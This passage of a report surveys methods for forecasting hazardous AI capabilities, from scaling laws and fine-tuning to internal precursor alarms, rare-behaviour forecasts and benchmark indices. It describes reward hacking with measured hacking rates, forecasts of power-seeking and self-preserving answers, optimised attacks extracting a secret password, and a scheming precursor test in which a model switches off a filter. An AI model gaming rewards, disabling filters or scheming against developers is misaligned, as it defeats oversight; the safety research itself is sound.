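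This explains some jumps but probably not all. Kendiukhov cites work in which sharp jumps remained even with continuous measures, and other work suggesting that an ability appears when a model's pre-training loss falls to a certain level, whatever the model's size. Schaeffer's own 2024 paper with Schoelkopf found that switching to a common continuous measure, the Brier score, did not make multiple-choice results predictable again.

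For safety, the all-or-nothing measure is often the right one, because an intruder who gets 28 of 30 steps right may still not control the network. Harm can therefore arrive suddenly even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. If a model's success rate per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the expected number of correct steps rises by less than a fifth, but the chance of completing all 30 rises more than 150-fold.

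A developer could still forecast success per step from the smooth curve and raise it to the thirtieth power, but this magnifies small errors. If the forecast is 95% and could be off by two percentage points either way, the chance of completing the task is anywhere from 11% to 40%. Bhagia and colleagues achieved that accuracy on the four tasks they predicted best, which were much simpler.

Real steps also differ in difficulty. A model might succeed 99% of the time on 29 of a task's 30 steps and 1% of the time on the other. Its average success rate per step is about 95.7%, which would suggest a 27% chance of completing the task, but the real chance is 0.7%. If the next model does as well on that step as on the others, the average rises by about three points and the chance of completing the task rises to 74%. To predict this jump, the developer would have to know which step was holding the model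 back. Models can also retry failed steps, as in the earlier network example, so a calculation that assumes one attempt per step may underestimate their chance of success.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

The laws so far mostly describe pre-training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed one for reinforcement learning after experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip). Because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, they used an S-shaped curve:

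R(C) = R₀ + (M − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and M is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the pass rate is halfway from R₀ to M, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on maths problems and correctly forecast the rest of the run, up to 100,000. The same approach worked for a larger model, from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. In three repeated runs, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02. The accuracy is good, but the developer had already used half the run's compute before making the first forecast. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

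The ceiling also depends on the training method. Changing the numerical precision of one calculation raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and some methods that performed better early in training performed worse by the end. A curve from last year's training method may therefore be a poor guide to this year's model, even if both years' models start from similar pretrained versions.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested extrapolation by fitting two kinds of curve to the first 200 steps of reinforcement learning, then continuing training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. One curve flattened towards a ceiling, while the other rose by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in computation. Both matched the first 200 steps almost perfectly, so the early fit gave no way to choose between them. After that, the steadily rising curve was closer for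 a model trained on maths alone, but it increasingly overestimated the performance of a model trained on maths and code, whose progress levelled off.

The forecasts were accurate on maths and less reliable on coding and planning. The researchers also gave two models, Qwen and Gemma, identical maths training, and on many tasks outside maths one improved while the other got worse. This is a problem for predicting hazardous capabilities, because they are usually side effects of other training, which the curves predicted worst.

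A developer might be able to use a checkpoint's loss to estimate what it will do after post-training, before it can do the task well. For *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on records of human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. As in the 30-step example, a model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was right. Models with lower pre-training loss did better after reinforcement learning, and the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as the amount of reinforcement learning increased. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in maths.

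That works within one kind of task and one training method, though, and the fit covered only puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had previously given a probability below 5%. It also made some wrong moves more likely. If reinforcement learning affects cyberattack skills similarly, a test run beforehand could miss an ability that the next few weeks of training would bring out.

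*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasting on a much wider range of training, using 682 real runs from many sources. Forecasters saw the first 20% of each run and predicted the rest. On a scale where 0 means no better than repeating the last value and 1 is perfect, the best language model scored 0.66 on the smooth loss curves of pre-training and fine-tuning. On reinforcement learning, it scored only 0.43, and the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison scored 0.13. Access to results from related runs reduced the error on loss curves by 39%, which suggests that large companies, with years of private records, can forecast better than outsiders. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

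### When every small model scores zero

Most of these successful predictions were based on some signal, whether a falling loss, an occasional correct solution or the first part of the same run. A developer worried about a new hazardous capability may find that every small model scores zero on it. A scaling law cannot give a forecast from those scores, because they fit both a curve that stays at zero and one that starts to rise just beyond the largest model tested.

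If a small model fails all of 1,000 independent attempts at a task, the tester can be about 95% confident that its true success rate is below 0.3%. But on the 30-step task, a 0.3% success rate corresponds to success on about 82% of individual steps. If the next model reached 95% per step, it would complete about one attempt in five. The small model could therefore fail 1,000 times and the next model could still be dangerous. Long, expensive tests more usually include ten or twenty attempts, and failing all of those would show much less.

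When small models score zero on a whole task, the developer can still look for signs that they are getting closer by scoring steps separately, making many more attempts, measuring the probability of a reference solution, or fine-tuning the models to expose the ability early. If several of these measures improve together over successive models, the developer has good reason to test the planned model early and often, even if it cannot predict when the full capability will arrive. If none improves, that is mildly reassuring, provided the testers have chosen the right steps and reference solution. Trends across released models can add a rough idea of timing.

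The developer will also have a good forecast of the planned model's loss, but this forecast can't show that the model will be harmless just because an earlier model with a similar loss was. Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities only if they trained on the same data. The 2026 work by Lourie and colleagues relies on this kind of link between loss and abilities, but companies change their data with almost every model. If a company adds a large amount of code, for example, the new model may be better at attacking networks than an earlier model with the same loss.

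## Experiments on how abilities appear during training

A developer whose small models all score zero on a task can fine-tune them on it and see which ones begin to succeed. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used such results to forecast roughly at what scale an ability would appear, then checked the forecasts against larger models. The forecasts worked for models trained with at most about four times as much computation as the small ones. Other researchers have run similar checks on memorised text, on a small circuit inside the model, and on behaviour too rare for ordinary tests to catch.

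### Fine-tuning small models to bring an ability forward

Snell and colleagues used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They chose four tests: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school maths problems), CommonsenseQA, and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). With only a few solved examples in the prompt, the smallest model stayed at or near chance throughout training, while the two larger ones began to succeed before training ended. The researchers forecast from the smallest model's checkpoints and used the larger models to check the forecasts.

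They described emergence with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

Score(L) = B + A·max(E − L, 0)

While the model's pre-training loss, L, is above E, the score stays at its floor, B. Once L falls below E, the score rises with slope A. The forecaster has to find E for models that have not been fine-tuned on the task.

Fine-tuning moves E to a higher loss, which means that weaker models start to succeed, and more fine-tuning examples move it further. The researchers therefore fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted a second curve:

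E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

They then followed this curve down to the few solved examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

Suppose the bend is at a loss of 2.50 with 8,000 examples, 2.29 with 1,000, and 2.15 with 250. Each halving of the data lowers the bend by about 0.07 (here α is 1). The curve reaches 1.78 at six examples, so models with a loss below that should show the ability without fine-tuning.

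On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true value (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). To find out how early they could have made the forecast, the researchers repeated it without the later checkpoints. It still worked with 4.3 times less computation than emergence required on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. These figures are a little noisy, since on GSM8K one forecast failed although another, made from earlier checkpoints, succeeded.

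A fourfold lead is smaller than Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer, and much smaller than the thousandfold extrapolation OpenAI made for GPT-4 on problems that small models could sometimes solve.

The method still worked in one case where the training data changed. The second version of OpenLLaMA was trained on a different collection of text from the first, and the fitted curves correctly predicted that it would start to succeed on MMLU at a higher loss. The two versions' training losses were not comparable, so the researchers measured the loss of both models on the same outside text.

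They also made a forecast they could not check. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, Meta's Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16% of problems, even at 70 billion parameters. From the curve, they predicted emergence at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The predicted point was 0.15 nats beyond the largest model, which corresponds to a model more than four times the size. By the same conversion, an error of 0.1 nats would be nearly a factor of three in size, so a forecast that counts as accurate in this study can still be off by most of a model generation.

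For a hazardous capability, the developer would also need a training set. The most informative ones in these experiments often had a few hundred examples, which for the network-breaking model would mean a few hundred worked examples of intrusions. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on a single task may be less effective when the task combines many skills, as an agent's work does. A developer can use this method only for abilities somebody has already thought of.

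### Forecasting what a model will memorise

A developer could forecast from unfinished versions of the large model instead of training small ones. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) compared how well the two methods predict memorisation. Memorisation matters because training data can contain personal details that a model might later repeat. The researchers gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. They used the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text in the same order.

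The aim was to predict which sequences the finished 12-billion-parameter model would memorise. A forecast's *precision* is the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Its *recall* is the share of memorised sequences that it correctly predicts, so low recall means missed warnings. The shares of computation below are estimated from model size and the amount of training text.

| Source of the forecast | Share of the full run's computation | Recall |
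|---|---|---|
| Finished 1.4-billion model | 12% | 55% |
| Checkpoint of the 12-billion model | 16% | 50% |
| Finished 2.8-billion model | 23% | 66% |
| Checkpoint of the 12-billion model | 30% | 58% |
| Finished 6.9-billion model | 58% | 80% |
| Checkpoint of the 12-billion model | 58% | 71% |
| Checkpoint of the 12-billion model | 86% | 92% |

For the same computation, the smaller fully trained models were better predictors than the checkpoints, even though the checkpoint figures cover only text that the earliest checkpoint had already been trained on. In the researchers' own comparison at equal computation, the smallest model that could use up the budget was the best predictor at about 10% of the full compute budget or more. Below about 1%, partly trained larger models were better predictors.

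Neither source was good enough to rule memorisation out. Precision was around 90% or higher for almost every predictor, so if a small model had memorised a sequence, the large one was very likely to memorise it too. But the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, had memorised only a fifth of the sequences that the large one did. An early draft of the paper reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the code, which the researchers later corrected.

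A checkpoint requires no extra training if the developer is going to train the large model anyway, whereas small models can provide a prediction before the large run begins. A developer who waits for 92% recall will already have used 86% of the computation. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models change during training, cites later experiments that may explain the late improvement. These found that memorisation rises sharply at the end of training, and that models gradually forget earlier text unless they are trained on it again.

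Predicting whether a model will memorise a particular passage is probably harder than predicting how good it will be at a general skill, so the recall figures may understate how much checkpoints can show about hacking ability. They still illustrate that a test that finds nothing partway through training can be weak evidence about the finished model.

### Watching for a circuit inside the model

The forecasts described so far rely on models' outputs. Researchers can also examine a model's internal parts, some of which form before the ability that depends on them. The best-studied case involves *attention heads*, components that let a model use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one.

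An *induction head* continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If an article has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, the induction head makes "Lovelace" a more likely next word. It depends on a simpler component, a *previous-token head*, which marks each token with the one before it, so the first "Lovelace" is marked with "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head finds the token with that mark and copies it. The previous-token head usually has to form first, so it can act as a precursor.

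Training settings largely determine when induction heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this equation:

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

N is the number of tokens the model has read when the heads appear, B is the number of sequences in each training step, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, N is about 46 million. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference across the range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

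This equation gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, but real runs also depend on the random numbers they start from. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes abilities that appeared abruptly, at points in training that varied with those numbers. Larger models acquired them earlier and more often.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when an ability would appear in each training run. Howe trained 30 tiny two-layer models on an invented language, changing only the random starting values between runs. The ability to copy repeated patterns appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the run. To predict it, Howe used an alarm that went off when a measure of how strongly any first-layer attention head attended to the previous token reached 0.10.

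The median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to that point. Runs with earlier alarms nearly always acquired the ability earlier (rank correlation 0.977). An alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps. By then the change was already under way, so a high correlation alone doesn't show that a warning is useful.

Howe then set a rule in advance that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. It did in all ten new runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different invented language.

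Halving the learning rate or the number of sequences per step more than doubled the number of steps between the alarm and the ability, so a rule based on a fixed number of steps is unreliable when these settings change. The ratio of the alarm step to the ability step varied much less. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came about 84% of the way to the ability, so an alarm at step 5,000 implies that the ability will appear at around step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. The rule based on this ratio was right in all five runs at a learning rate Howe had not tried before.

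To measure false alarms, Howe also trained fifteen models that could not acquire the ability. Ten were trained on text with no repetition, which gave them no examples of copying. The other five had only one layer, too few for the circuit. None set off the alarm.

Howe next designed a language to defeat the alarm. The next token depended partly on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head was useful even if the model could not copy patterns. Howe blocked the copying ability in ten runs, but the head still formed and the alarm went off in all ten. The head was a sign of the copying ability only when it had no other use in the model.

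Howe fixed this by requiring the previous-token head and the first slight improvement in copying to appear at the same measurement. The combined alarm gave no false alarms on the ten blocked runs in either language. In the trap language, it ranked ten normal runs in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

### How far precursors carry

Howe's results show that a named ability with a known precursor can be forecast in small models. Forecasting an ability such as taking over a network would be much harder, because nobody knows which circuits it needs. Researchers knew what to look for before an induction head because they had already studied the circuits in finished models. Taking over a network probably draws on reading code, planning and recovering from errors, all of which are also useful for harmless work. An alarm based on one of these skills could fail as the previous-token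 alarm did in the trap language.

A large developer also trains one flagship model at a time, so it can't measure an alarm's reliability over 30 similar runs. Howe suggests that developers create a set of blocked runs by removing the data that an ability depends on. These runs would help measure false alarms, but the developer would have to know which data to remove and pay for the extra training.

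A monitor that worked on a company's last model might also fail on its next one if the training method changes. Before the language experiments, Howe studied 466 runs of *grokking*, in which a model memorises its training examples long before it can handle new ones. The monitor that best avoided false alarms on ordinary runs no longer gave advance warning when Howe altered the training. A simpler monitor kept working, but it was prone to false alarms on models that resembled successful ones without ever acquiring the ability.

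*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, finds that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective. Researchers usually identify a mechanism in the finished model and then trace it back through saved checkpoints. This can show that a precursor existed, but not that anyone would have recognised it at the time. Howe's tests on new runs avoid that problem, though only for one simple ability.

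Some evidence comes from a more complicated behaviour, *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes an internal score, measured during reinforcement learning, that predicts later hacking. The score correctly ranked two groups of checkpoints that current behaviour alone would have ranked in the wrong order. The first group had a high internal score but hacked in fewer than 5% of attempts, and its hacking rate was 37% twenty steps later. The second group had a low internal score but was already hacking in 15% to 30% of attempts, and its rate was 25% after the same interval.

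That result is promising, but it concerns a propensity rather than a capability, and the researchers already had examples in which the flawed scoring and the true goal disagreed. *SimHack* (2026) addresses the harder problem of predicting reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins. Testing the starting model is not enough, because a model that seldom hacks at first may discover an exploit that training then rapidly reinforces. The forecast must also account for the training tasks, their order, and settings such as the learning rate.

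### Behaviours too rare for tests to catch

A finished model can also do things that its testers never see, because users run it far more often. Suppose a model behaves dangerously once in a million uses. Testers who run it 10,000 times have about a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour, or 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, and they would need roughly three million tests for a 95% chance. Ten million uses would produce the behaviour about ten times.

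*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test by measuring a probability instead of counting failures. A request that the model refuses every time in a short test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer. The researchers call this chance the request's *elicitation probability*, p. Most of the danger often comes from the few requests with the highest p, so they forecast the highest p the model will encounter when it receives many more requests.

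They first convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

For the most dangerous requests, a plot of this score against the logarithm of the number of requests is often close to a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests expected in real use.

For example, suppose that among 1,000 test requests, the highest probability of a harmful answer is 10⁻⁶ and the tenth-highest is 10⁻⁸. The tenth-highest is roughly the probability expected for the worst of 100 requests, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, when the number of requests grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a probability of about 10^−4.5, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−3.4, or 1 in 2,400. The test can be used to forecast this growth in risk even though it produced no harmful answers.

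Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

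Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence of instructions. This takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a key word. Their forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the worst request would succeed in more than half of its attempts. They also forecast a propensity, the tendency to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different developer instructions. Those forecasts of the worst-case probability were off by 0.05 on average.

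Going from 10,000 tests to ten million uses is a thousandfold extrapolation, about the longest the researchers checked. Popular models handle billions of requests a day. The method also assumes that test requests come from the same mixture as real ones, but attackers change their requests when the first ones fail.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts labelled toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

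One cause is a rare kind of request that the test set doesn't contain. In another of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a set of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary attempts, and a line extended from those scores doesn't account for the optimised attacks. The actual trend can also bend upwards beyond the test data, and the extended line would miss that too.

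To make forecasts more accurate, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned the model itself so that a forecast from a small test set matched the worst results in a larger one. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold and made the worst leaks much less likely. They trained language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The method requires examples of the rare requests during training, so it doesn't help with types of attack that nobody has anticipated.

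### Predicting misalignment from training data

A developer can also check data for problems before training on it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for predicting changes in a model's propensities rather than its abilities. It contains more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would make the model more prone to a failure such as deception or flattery.

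The researchers' best system has an AI auditor read samples of the data and rate how strongly they push towards a given bad behaviour. It combines the ratings with how often that behaviour usually appears and how prone the model already is to it. Given one case in which the behaviour appeared and one in which it did not, the system rated the first as riskier about 80% of the time. Leading models that only read the question and a sample of the data did so between 48% and 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

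In the benchmark, the researchers trained models only by fine-tuning them on sets of 1,000 examples, and measured the results with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from a real dataset, the trained models usually chose fewer bad answers on those questions. The benefit was unclear in longer simulated conversations.

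## Whether general scores and warning tests reveal hazardous abilities

Most of these methods work only for an ability or behaviour that somebody has already identified. Developers track a model's general score anyway, and they would be better protected if it also showed how dangerous the model was. Hazardous knowledge does rise roughly with the general score among models trained on similar data, but one team of researchers eliminated this relationship by removing less than a tenth of the documents from a model's training data.

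### How many benchmarks become one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and it stops being useful once leading models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from a research group that tracks progress in AI, gets around this by combining many benchmarks (41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*). The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the score that a model should get on each one:

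Score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A is the model's ability, which is also its index value, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, s, sets how fast the score changes around that point. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model whose ability improved from 140 to 150 would rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

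Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from a table of benchmark scores, in which most models have scores for only some of the benchmarks. A benchmark gets a high difficulty if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it, and a model gets a high ability if it does well on difficult benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

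Scores close to 0% or 100% reveal little about how capable a model is. On ARC-AGI, the formula gives a score below 1% both for a model rated 100 on the index and for a much better one rated 120. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. For the same reason, a hazardous-ability test that every model fails would add almost nothing to the index.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models. The researchers used a single number for simplicity, though they acknowledged that it cannot really describe what a model can do. The formula still worked fairly well, accounting for about four-fifths of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

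### Models that stand above their index

Suppose an index uses four benchmarks, in maths, science, law and hacking, each with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model scores 50% in maths, science and law but 80% in hacking. Its hacking score alone implies an ability of 164, but the ability that best fits all four results is about 153, which predicts a hacking score of 57.5%. If the index used 40 ordinary benchmarks, with the model scoring 50% on each, and one hacking benchmark, the best fit would be 150.3, so the hacking result would barely affect the model's estimated ability.

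The real index is at least that lopsided. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch adds 34 to calculate a separate cyber index. Epoch also publishes maths and software engineering versions, which re-estimate each model's ability from the benchmarks in that field alone. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Anthropic's Claude models score above their general index in software engineering and below it in maths, although the maths gap for two recent models is less than a point.

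Epoch scales each of these versions to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the versions can show that one model has jumped ahead in hacking, but not whether hacking ability is improving faster than other abilities.

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field. If a developer used this general score to decide which models needed safety tests, a model built for biology or for finding software flaws could go untested.

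Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single component explains about half of the variation in benchmark scores. A much smaller component, of borderline statistical significance, separates models that are good at agentic tasks from those that are good at vision and advanced maths. Claude models cluster at the agentic end.

The article offers two explanations for the large component. There may be one underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything, or there may be many unrelated abilities that rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to train them all. Ordinary benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but if there is one underlying ability, a high general score is a warning about every hazardous skill, including skills that nobody trained. If there are many, a model's hazardous skills depend on whether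 its training covered them or something close to them. The article takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for many abilities.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model instead of a single overall score, partly because a single scale of difficulty cannot represent benchmarks that are trivial for people but hard for AI models.

### General scores and hazardous knowledge

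*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known comparison between general ability and hazardous knowledge. The researchers gave 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve ordinary benchmarks, then compared it with the models' results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to weapons and cyberattacks but not itself dangerous. The comparison is now dated, since its strongest models were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B.

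Models with higher general scores nearly always had more hazardous knowledge. The rank correlations were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity, and they are negative only because Ren and colleagues counted a wrong answer as the safe result. Training computation alone predicted hazardous knowledge about as well. The ordinary benchmarks correlated with one another less strongly, at 67.5% on average, although any test tends to agree better with a combined score than with another single test.

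Even correlations this high allow sizeable prediction errors. If the relation were a straight line with a correlation of 0.875, the typical error in predicting a model's hazardous knowledge would be about half the spread among all 26 models, which included one with only half a billion parameters. The leading models at any given time are much closer together, so an error of that size could exceed the differences between them.

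More recently, Epoch AI found similar figures across 17 ordinary benchmarks, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between two benchmarks in the same category, such as maths, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A developer who knew only a model's maths and reading scores could make a reasonable guess about its coding score, but the guess would sometimes be badly wrong.

### A jump in hacking ability

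One such surprise came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an early version of the cyber index and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview also rose above the trend on Anthropic's own version of the general index, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* describes, so part of the jump may have come from a general improvement in the model's abilities.

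The jump was hard to see at first. Some testers had used an early checkpoint, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5 and much weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners. Scores on several benchmarks were also close to the maximum, where models of very different ability score nearly the same. The gap became clear only after other researchers published harder tests. Developers therefore have to keep replacing their hazard tests, because a test that is too hard to give any warning can become too easy within a few model generations.

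Even an index for a single field can hide important differences between skills. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write code that exploits it. Epoch found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits, but was less sure that it was much better at finding flaws. Organisations using the model reported far more flaws than usual, but Anthropic's programme had also given them up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned.

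If earlier models could already find flaws but seldom exploit them, a model that is better at writing exploits removes the main obstacle to a successful attack. The chance of a break-in would then rise much more than the average of the two skills, as in the example of the task with one hard step.

### Removing the knowledge and keeping the score

Comparing existing models cannot show whether general ability and hazardous knowledge must rise together, because developers train most models on much the same text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different text, with the same design and number of training tokens.

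The baseline model learned from all the data. For the others, the researchers removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological hazards. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a final phase focused on specialised, high-quality text. A milder filter used a small AI classifier in the final phase to keep documents that mentioned the terms harmlessly. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

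The filtered models did about as well as the baseline on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. But they did no better than chance on hazard-related biology questions that required judging each answer without seeing the alternatives. They also scored lower than the baseline on multiple-choice questions, though those results are harder to interpret. The researchers found that always picking the longest answer would get 46% of the original WMDP biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of the correlation that Ren and colleagues measured may therefore come from stronger models being better at multiple-choice tests.

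A model can also score badly because the test fails to draw out knowledge that the model has. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of hazard-related text, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models regained much less of the knowledge than models whose developers had tried to suppress it after pre-training. This suggests that the filtered models really lacked the knowledge.

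Ren's study shows that a general score was a fairly good guide to hazardous knowledge among the models that existed in 2024. O'Brien's experiment shows that this depended on the training data, since two models can have nearly the same general score even when only one has the hazardous knowledge. A model could presumably also have more hazardous ability than is usual for its general score, as in the earlier example of a company that adds a large amount of code to the training data.

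The experiment tested only knowledge, which is one part of a hazardous capability. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well, so a search tool could make up for some of what they had not learned. A person with the same tool could also find the passage without the model. Much larger models might work out missing facts from related ones. Hacking would probably be harder to filter out than biology, because it relies heavily on ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn.

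### Tests that are meant to sound early

If the general score is an unreliable guide, a developer can test for the hazard directly. But a direct test gives a warning only once the ability is present, which may leave too little time to build safeguards. Precursor evaluations are meant to give an earlier warning by testing for skills that develop before the hazardous ability does. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tracks such skills, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

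The formula behind the Epoch index shows how a precursor test should give warning. Suppose the precursor test has a difficulty of 140, the direct test has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.2. A model that scores 140 on the index passes half of the precursor tasks but only 12% of the direct ones. Index scores rose 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), so the developer might expect several months before the direct score reached 50%.

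That holds only if the two tests require the same ability. If the precursor is a general coding test and the model is 14 points better at hacking than at coding, the model will already pass 69% of the direct tasks when it reaches 50% on the precursor.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are some way behind the leaders, uses precursors mainly to save effort. A company sets low score limits on tests of general ability and hazard-related skills that take little effort to run. A model goes on to more intensive tests for catastrophic risks if it exceeds any limit or has had special training on chemical or biological data. Other models need no further testing for these risks. The training condition catches some of the specialised models that a general score would miss.

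The template also describes how to rule out a hazardous capability using a precursor, a task so basic to the capability that a model unable to do it very likely lacks the capability. The company has to show that the model cannot do the task even after the kind of effort a thief with the weights might make, including fine-tuning and better tools. A model that can do the task may still lack other abilities that the hazardous capability requires.

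Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that companies have little basis for relying on precursors, because nobody has shown that hazardous abilities arrive in a fixed order, or that the gap between a precursor and the hazard is longer than the interval between tests. A single improvement, such as a better way of using the model, could produce both at once. In their example of how far a poor test can mislead, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a common type in one benchmark. When other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

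They conclude that a failed test is not strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. This is true of most tests, which involve modest effort, but it seems too strong as a general rule. A failure after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on relevant text, as in O'Brien's experiment, is much better evidence than a failure with a simple prompt. The objection about timing is harder to answer, because a developer cannot know the size of the gap between the two abilities until both have appeared.

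### Apollo Research's check of its own warning tests

Apollo Research has compared its precursor tests with the later tests they were meant to anticipate. In May 2024, it designed precursor tests for *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. Some of the tests required a model to reason about itself. In one, the model had to write an email containing a particular word, notice that a filter was garbling the word, and switch the filter off. Other tests required it to track what somebody else knew, for instance by organising a party without revealing a surprise. In December 2024, Apollo published tests of scheming itself.

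Apollo Research ran both sets of tests on 22 models, 100 times per test, for *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025). Each test had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones.

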